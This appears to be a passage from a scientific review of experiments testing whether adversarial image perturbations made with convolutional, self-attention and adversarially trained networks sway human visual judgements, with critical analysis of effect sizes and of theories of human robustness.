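The team next compared two kinds of network to find out which properties make a network's perturbations influence people. A convolutional network applies small filters across the picture, much as neurons in early visual cortex respond to small parts of the scene. A self-attention network cuts the picture into patches and uses information from all of them to process each one. The researchers trained both on the same photographs, and the networks' ImageNet accuracy was almost equal, at 86.3% and 86.6%.

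In a version of Experiment 4, people followed perturbations from the convolutional networks on 51.5% of trials and those from the self-attention networks on 52.5%. Both rates were above chance, but the difference between them was not statistically significant.

Experiment 5 compared the two kinds of network directly. The researchers used each kind to perturb the same picture towards the same target, with a limit of 16, and 396 people chose the version that looked more like the target. They preferred the self-attention version by 10 to 13 percentage points. If that margin is measured from chance, as in the other experiments, they chose that version on about 61% of trials.

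The self-attention perturbations seemed to follow the contours of the original picture. To measure this, the team smoothed each perturbation with a filter that preserves strong edges, ran an edge detector and counted the edge elements. The self-attention perturbations contained more. People also tended to prefer the version with more edges, but the correlation across pairs was only 0.16, so edge count explains little of the variation between pairs.

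The researchers suggest that self-attention networks represent images in a more human-like way than convolutional networks. When an image's shape and texture conflicted, the self-attention network classified it by shape 46.9% of the time, compared with 41.7% for the convolutional network.

Experiment 5 is weaker evidence for this than the size of the effect suggests. Both versions had the same target, so a general preference for clearer structure would not cancel out as it does in Experiment 4. The team ruled out differences in brightness and contrast, but people drawn to crisp edges might pick the self-attention version whatever question they were asked. In the version of Experiment 4 that cancels such preferences, self-attention had only a one-point advantage, though the comparison is rough because the perturbation sizes may have differed between the two tests. Asking people which version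 looked more like some unrelated object would have tested for such a preference directly.

The finding that perturbations made with either kind of network influence people's judgements is better supported. Self-attention networks are wired very differently from the visual cortex, so the sensitivity they share with people probably doesn't depend on similar wiring. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute it to higher-order statistics of natural images, meaning relationships among many pixels, such as edges that continue across a picture. Any system that learns from natural scenes may pick these up, but people seem to give them far less weight than networks do.

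### The concern about influence on large populations

The researchers worry that perturbations could influence many people at once. The effect on each person may be weak, but software can generate perturbations automatically for a chosen purpose, and viewers may dismiss them as noise. Their example is a politician's photograph altered to look slightly more like a cat. They say it is unknown whether the method could change something like how trustworthy the politician seems.

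In his talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, team member Sohl-Dickstein (2023) goes further, treating the result as a reason to worry about manipulative content optimised for particular people, such as video that a machine adapts to a viewer's history. He also asked the audience which of two pictures looked more like a cat, and about 50% more people raised their hands for the perturbed one. That is a split of about 60 to 40, much larger than the "2 to 3%" bias he reported from the experiment. However, the demonstration used a single pair, and people could see how others voted.

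An effect that researchers can reliably detect in a population isn't necessarily important. The participants had to choose between nearly identical pictures and had no other basis for a decision. People have stronger reasons for most choices they make outside the laboratory. The noise model shows how quickly such reasons would reduce the effect of a perturbation as strong as the one that produced the 52% result. Suppose a million people each choose between two options, and the perturbation pushes them away from the one they already favour.

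| Strength of existing preference, in standard deviations of the noise | Favoured option chosen without perturbation | With perturbation | Net choices changed per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 48.0% | 20,000 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 82.9% | 12,400 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 97.4% | 2,800 |
| 3 | 99.87% | 99.84% | 240 |

So the concern is most reasonable for choices that people make almost at random, such as which of several similar thumbnails to click. Even then, perturbations would have to shift preferences as they shift judgements of resemblance, which the experiments didn't test. Participants also made their choices only while the pictures were on the screen, so the experiments provide no evidence of a lasting influence on beliefs or behaviour.

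The study did not test watermarks, the hidden marks that identify AI-generated pictures, although The Decoder's *Human perception can be subtly influenced by watermarked AI images* presents the result as a finding about them. A watermark has to be readable by a detector, but there is no reason for it to push a picture towards another category unless its designers optimise it to do so.

### Later checks and related experiments

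The published results have not changed since 2023. *Author Correction* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2024) altered only picture credits and references. As of late 2026, no independent team appears to have published a critique or direct replication of Experiments 2 to 4. The participants' responses are public, so other researchers could reanalyse how the bias varies between people and pictures.

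The nearest follow-up used a different task and a different kind of network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked their best adversarially trained network on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Three people then named the object in each of the 2,629 attacked pictures that the network got wrong. Their average accuracy was about 64%, which was 25% lower than on the clean versions.

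This effect is far larger than a two-point bias, and it appeared when people simply named what they saw, with no time limit. But the three people were members of the research team, and they classified the clean pictures after the attacked ones, so some may already have been familiar. The test also covered only pictures on which the attack had fooled a strong network. CIFAR-10 pictures are just 32 pixels wide, which leaves little detail for identifying an object after an attack.

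Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the attacked pictures no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The perturbation seems to have changed the visible content of these pictures, so a person who reports the new object is not necessarily making a perceptual mistake. Veerabadran's perturbations left the object recognisable and affected only how people compared two versions of it.

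## Perturbations made with adversarially trained networks and human categories

Veerabadran's perturbations barely affected people, but they were made with standard networks, and the ones Bartoldson made with a robust network often changed how people labeled the images. People may therefore seem stable partly because some attacks use poor models of human vision.

In 2023 Gaziv and colleagues tested this directly. They made perturbations with a standard ResNet50 and with three robust versions, trained against l2 perturbations of up to 1, 3 or 10, and compared the effects on people. The experiment, whose published version is *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, worked as follows:

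1. The researchers took photographs from nine categories, such as dog, frog, crab and insect.
2. They used projected gradient descent to push each photograph away from its correct category, or towards one of the other eight, at l2 limits from 0.1 to 50.
3. The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 ms, about 6 degrees wide and with no mask afterwards.
4. They then chose one of nine labelled buttons, with no time limit.

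The table gives the results at an l2 limit of 30. The robust network is the one trained at a limit of 3, which worked best.

| Change to the photograph | People's answers |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6% wrong |
| Random noise, up to this size | 13.4% wrong |
| Standard network, away from the correct category | Only weakly affected |
| Standard network, towards a chosen category | No targeted effect |
| Blending in a photograph from the chosen category | No more choices of that category than without it |
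| Robust network, away from the correct category | About 90% no longer the original category |
| Robust network, towards a chosen category | 60% the chosen category |

The 90% figure is less informative than it looks, because someone who couldn't recognise the picture and guessed at random would also miss the original category 89% of the time. The targeted result is stronger evidence, since a random guess would match the target category only 11% of the time. Targeting also succeeded 51% to 55% of the time on photographs from other sources.

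The standard and robust networks had the same design and differed only in training, so the stability of people's categories under the standard network's perturbations is only weak evidence that those categories are stable in general. The contrast fits the different-features reading, in which robust networks rely more on features that people use. Blurring in the eye could still explain part of the contrast, because Li and colleagues found that perturbations for robust networks contain more low frequencies, which survive blurring better.

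### Whether people made a mistake

The l2 limit of 30 exceeds the size of 20 at which Guo and colleagues warned that an experimenter could paste in the target. Lee and DiCarlo worked on both papers. If spread evenly, a change of 30 alters each color value by about 20 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, so many participants could probably have noticed it.

The blending control shows that the perturbation did more than mix in another picture. Two photographs in this collection are typically about 130 apart, so blending up to the limit moves one less than a quarter of the way to the other. But blending spreads the new object thinly over the whole image. The same limit would let an experimenter change a patch 35 pixels on a side by half the full range. At this display size, the patch would be about one degree wide, which is large enough to fit a small frog but too small to hide a large dog.

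The robust network probably reshaped parts of the original animal efficiently into the target. People who answered "frog" may have correctly reported what the picture now showed, as with many of the pictures in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues. The finding is still surprising, because a picture people call a frog can be much closer to a photograph of a dog than another photograph usually is.

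### Comparison with the sizes that affect IT

| l2 size | Effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | Single sites in monkey IT change their firing |
| 4 | A non-preferred picture evokes as much firing at a site as a preferred one, on average |
| 9 | People choose the target category more than 10% of the time |
| 30 | People choose the target category 60% of the time |

The value of 9 is approximate. Gaziv and colleagues report it for their best network, along with 47 for blending and 196 for the least robust of the three robust networks. The last two values are outside the range they say they searched, 0 to 30, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact values.

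Changing people's answers seems to take perturbations several times larger than changing the responses of single IT sites. This could mean that averaging or late correction protects judgement, but the difference may also arise because Guo and colleagues tuned their perturbations to the recorded sites, whereas Gaziv's team did not fit their networks to the participants.

A robust network is a better comparison, because its units are about as sensitive as IT sites and it has no later stage that repairs errors. Gaziv's team tested the perturbations on a second robust network, trained the same way from a different random start. People needed perturbations about twice as large as this network did for the same disruption. That factor of two is the strongest evidence in these data for extra protection in people, and it may only reflect that the second network was much more like the attacked one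 than a person is.

### Images on which robust networks disagree

A robust network can share features with people and still place category boundaries differently. Reznik and colleagues looked for images that expose such differences. They used four strong robust networks and an image generator trained on photographs. An evolutionary search adjusted the generator's inputs until one network classified the image as, for example, a lion and another classified it as a race car.

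The researchers used six pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of classes. For each combination, they kept the three images on which the networks disagreed most strongly, for a total of 1,008 images. Sixty people judged 168 images each, choosing between the two classes without a time limit, so each image was judged by ten people.

| Source of the prediction | Agreement with one person's choice |
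|---|---|
| Each of the four networks, on images made to divide it from another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| Each of the four networks, on images made to divide two others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks, average | 67.3% |
| Another person, average | 81.3% |
| Majority of the other nine people, on the images in the first row | 85.0% to 86.8% |

The networks in the first row did no better on images that all ten people classified the same way or when people said they were certain.

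The four chance-level scores had to average about 50%, because the two networks always gave opposite answers and every human choice therefore matched exactly one of them. A single network could still score much higher. When the researchers simulated people whose choices followed one network's predictions, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The real result therefore shows that none of the four networks was clearly closer to people than the others, but it would look the same if each network had been right in half of the cases where it disagreed with another network.

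Results from the 17 networks not used to make the images are better evidence of a general mismatch. These networks' answers matched people's answers 14 percentage points less often than people's answers matched each other, and the more robust networks matched people no more often. This may be partly because adversarial training controls a network's answers only for images close to photographs. Reznik's images were not slightly altered photographs, so the results don't measure how easily a small perturbation changes a person's answer. But Gaziv's largest perturbations were also well above the limit of 3 used to train their best network.

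Recordings from monkeys show a similar mismatch on ordinary test pictures. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) analysed how neurons in V4 and IT responded to 3,200 pictures from eight categories. For each pair of categories, they found the direction in neural activity that best separated the two, and measured where each picture fell along it. These positions correlated at 0.57 between two monkeys, but at 0.29 on average between monkeys and 43 standard networks. Adversarial training made networks more like each other but did not make them more like the monkeys.

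### Why the measured effect is a lower bound

The measured effect on people is a lower bound, as it was for single IT sites and for the groups of sites that Gaziv and colleagues later steered, because experimenters can test only the perturbations a network suggests. For a perturbation within the limit ε,

P(answer changes | x + δ(network)) ≤ max P(answer changes | x + δ), over all δ with an l2 size of at most ε

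Here P is the probability that the person changes category, x is the photograph and δ(network) is the perturbation computed on the network. Apart from sampling error, the inequality holds however good the network is. Reznik's results suggest that the two sides could differ greatly, because the smallest change that crosses a network's category boundary may not be the smallest that crosses a person's.

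Suppose the boundary between two of a person's answers is flat, and their answer changes when the picture moves a distance d in the direction they are most sensitive to. A perturbation in another direction must have size d/c to change the answer, where c is the cosine of the angle between the two directions.

| Overlap c | Smallest effective perturbation, if the network's perturbation needs a size of 30 |
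|---|---|
| 1 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 15 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 3 |

Nobody has measured this overlap in people, so its true size could be anywhere in the table's range. For the same reason, Gaziv and colleagues describe their estimates as lower bounds.

Searching for adversarial perturbations by testing candidates on a person instead of a network is impractical. The search that Reznik and colleagues used tries 22 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds, so a person might have to judge 11,000 pictures to produce one perturbed image. Individuals could therefore have weaknesses that no experiment has found.

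In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead tuned a separate network to each of 18 people, using that person's classifications of about 500 ambiguous handwritten digits. For pairs of participants, they then used the two networks to create digits that one person should read as a 3, for example, and the other as a 7.

The pairs gave the two intended answers about 3% more often than with digits not made for them. Among those cases, the share in which each person gave the answer meant for them rose by about 12%. The researchers created new digits instead of slightly altering clear ones, so the experiment doesn't show how small a personal perturbation could be. It does support the idea that a better model of the observer gives an attacker more influence.

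Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would correctly name about 90% of CIFAR-10 test pictures after an attack on their best network, assuming people are right whenever the network is. They point out that this figure doesn't describe how people would perform if the attack had targeted people instead of the network.

### Larger categories instead of a filter

If the visual system has no filter, something else must explain why standard networks are so much easier to fool than people. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose that a network puts far more images in each category than people do. Any photograph, even one of a dog, would then be very close to some image that the network classifies as a cat.

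They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for a category c:

PM(c) = { x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > p₀ }

D is the number of pixel values, p(c | x) is the probability the network gives to category c for image x, and p₀ is a confidence threshold, usually 0.9. To sample the set, the researchers start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network's confidence exceeds the threshold. They repeat this many times and measure how widely the resulting images vary, using the participation ratio:

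d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance of the images along one of their main directions of variation. If three directions have equal variance and the rest have none, d is 3. If the three variances are 10, 1 and 1, d is only 1.4.

| Images | Pixel values | d for a standard network's category | d for photographs of one category |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | About 3,060 | About 10 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | More than 130,000 | About 20 |

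The researchers call the mismatch exponential because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. CLIP, a network that matches pictures to text, gave similar results. Its set for a string of random letters was as large as its set for "a photo of a bedroom".

Among 18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional categories. The categories of the most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250, and most samples from them looked like noise. Samples from a few categories with the lowest dimensions showed recognisable animals.

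To explain why dimension matters, Salvatore and colleagues model a category as a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random among all possible images. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid includes the term

(D − d) / 6

For CIFAR-10, the first term falls from about 509 when d is 20 to 2 when d is 3,060. A second term depends on the ellipsoid's width. In their simulation, the total squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50, or a final distance of about 7. That is still four times the largest l2 size of a standard CIFAR-10 attack with a limit of 8/255, so the model explains why the distance falls as d rises but not how small real attacks can be. When they measured actual networks, the squared distance fell towards zero for the highest-dimensional categories.

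The comparison with people is the weakest part of the argument. The researchers assumed, without testing anyone, that natural photographs of a category represent all the images people would confidently assign to it. But people also recognise drawings and noisy photographs. In Gaziv's experiment, random noise with an l2 size of up to 30 hardly affected people's answers, so human categories must extend some way in a huge number of directions.

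The two sets of images also had different starting points. The network's samples started from noise, and a standard network needs only a tiny change to classify noise as a cat, so they remained almost pure noise, which by itself has a participation ratio close to D. The human set started from photographs. When Gaziv and colleagues started from noise and altered it by up to 30, people chose the target category 70% of the time. Two random noise images of that resolution are about 158 apart, so the altered pictures must have kept much of the variety of the original noise, and their participation ratio would probably be far above 20. However, people had to choose one of nine categories, and many of the pictures were unconvincing, so the pictures might not meet a human equivalent of the 0.9 threshold.

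The sampling procedure may also produce part of the link between robustness and dimension. A robust network requires larger changes to the noise before it becomes confident, so its samples look less like noise. The confidence threshold of 0.9 makes these changes larger still, because robust networks usually give only 60% to 70% confidence to CIFAR-10 photographs they classify correctly.

According to this account, people resist perturbations made for standard networks because the altered image of a dog still falls outside the human category "cat". This explanation doesn't require the visual system to remove the perturbation, but it doesn't rule out a filter either.
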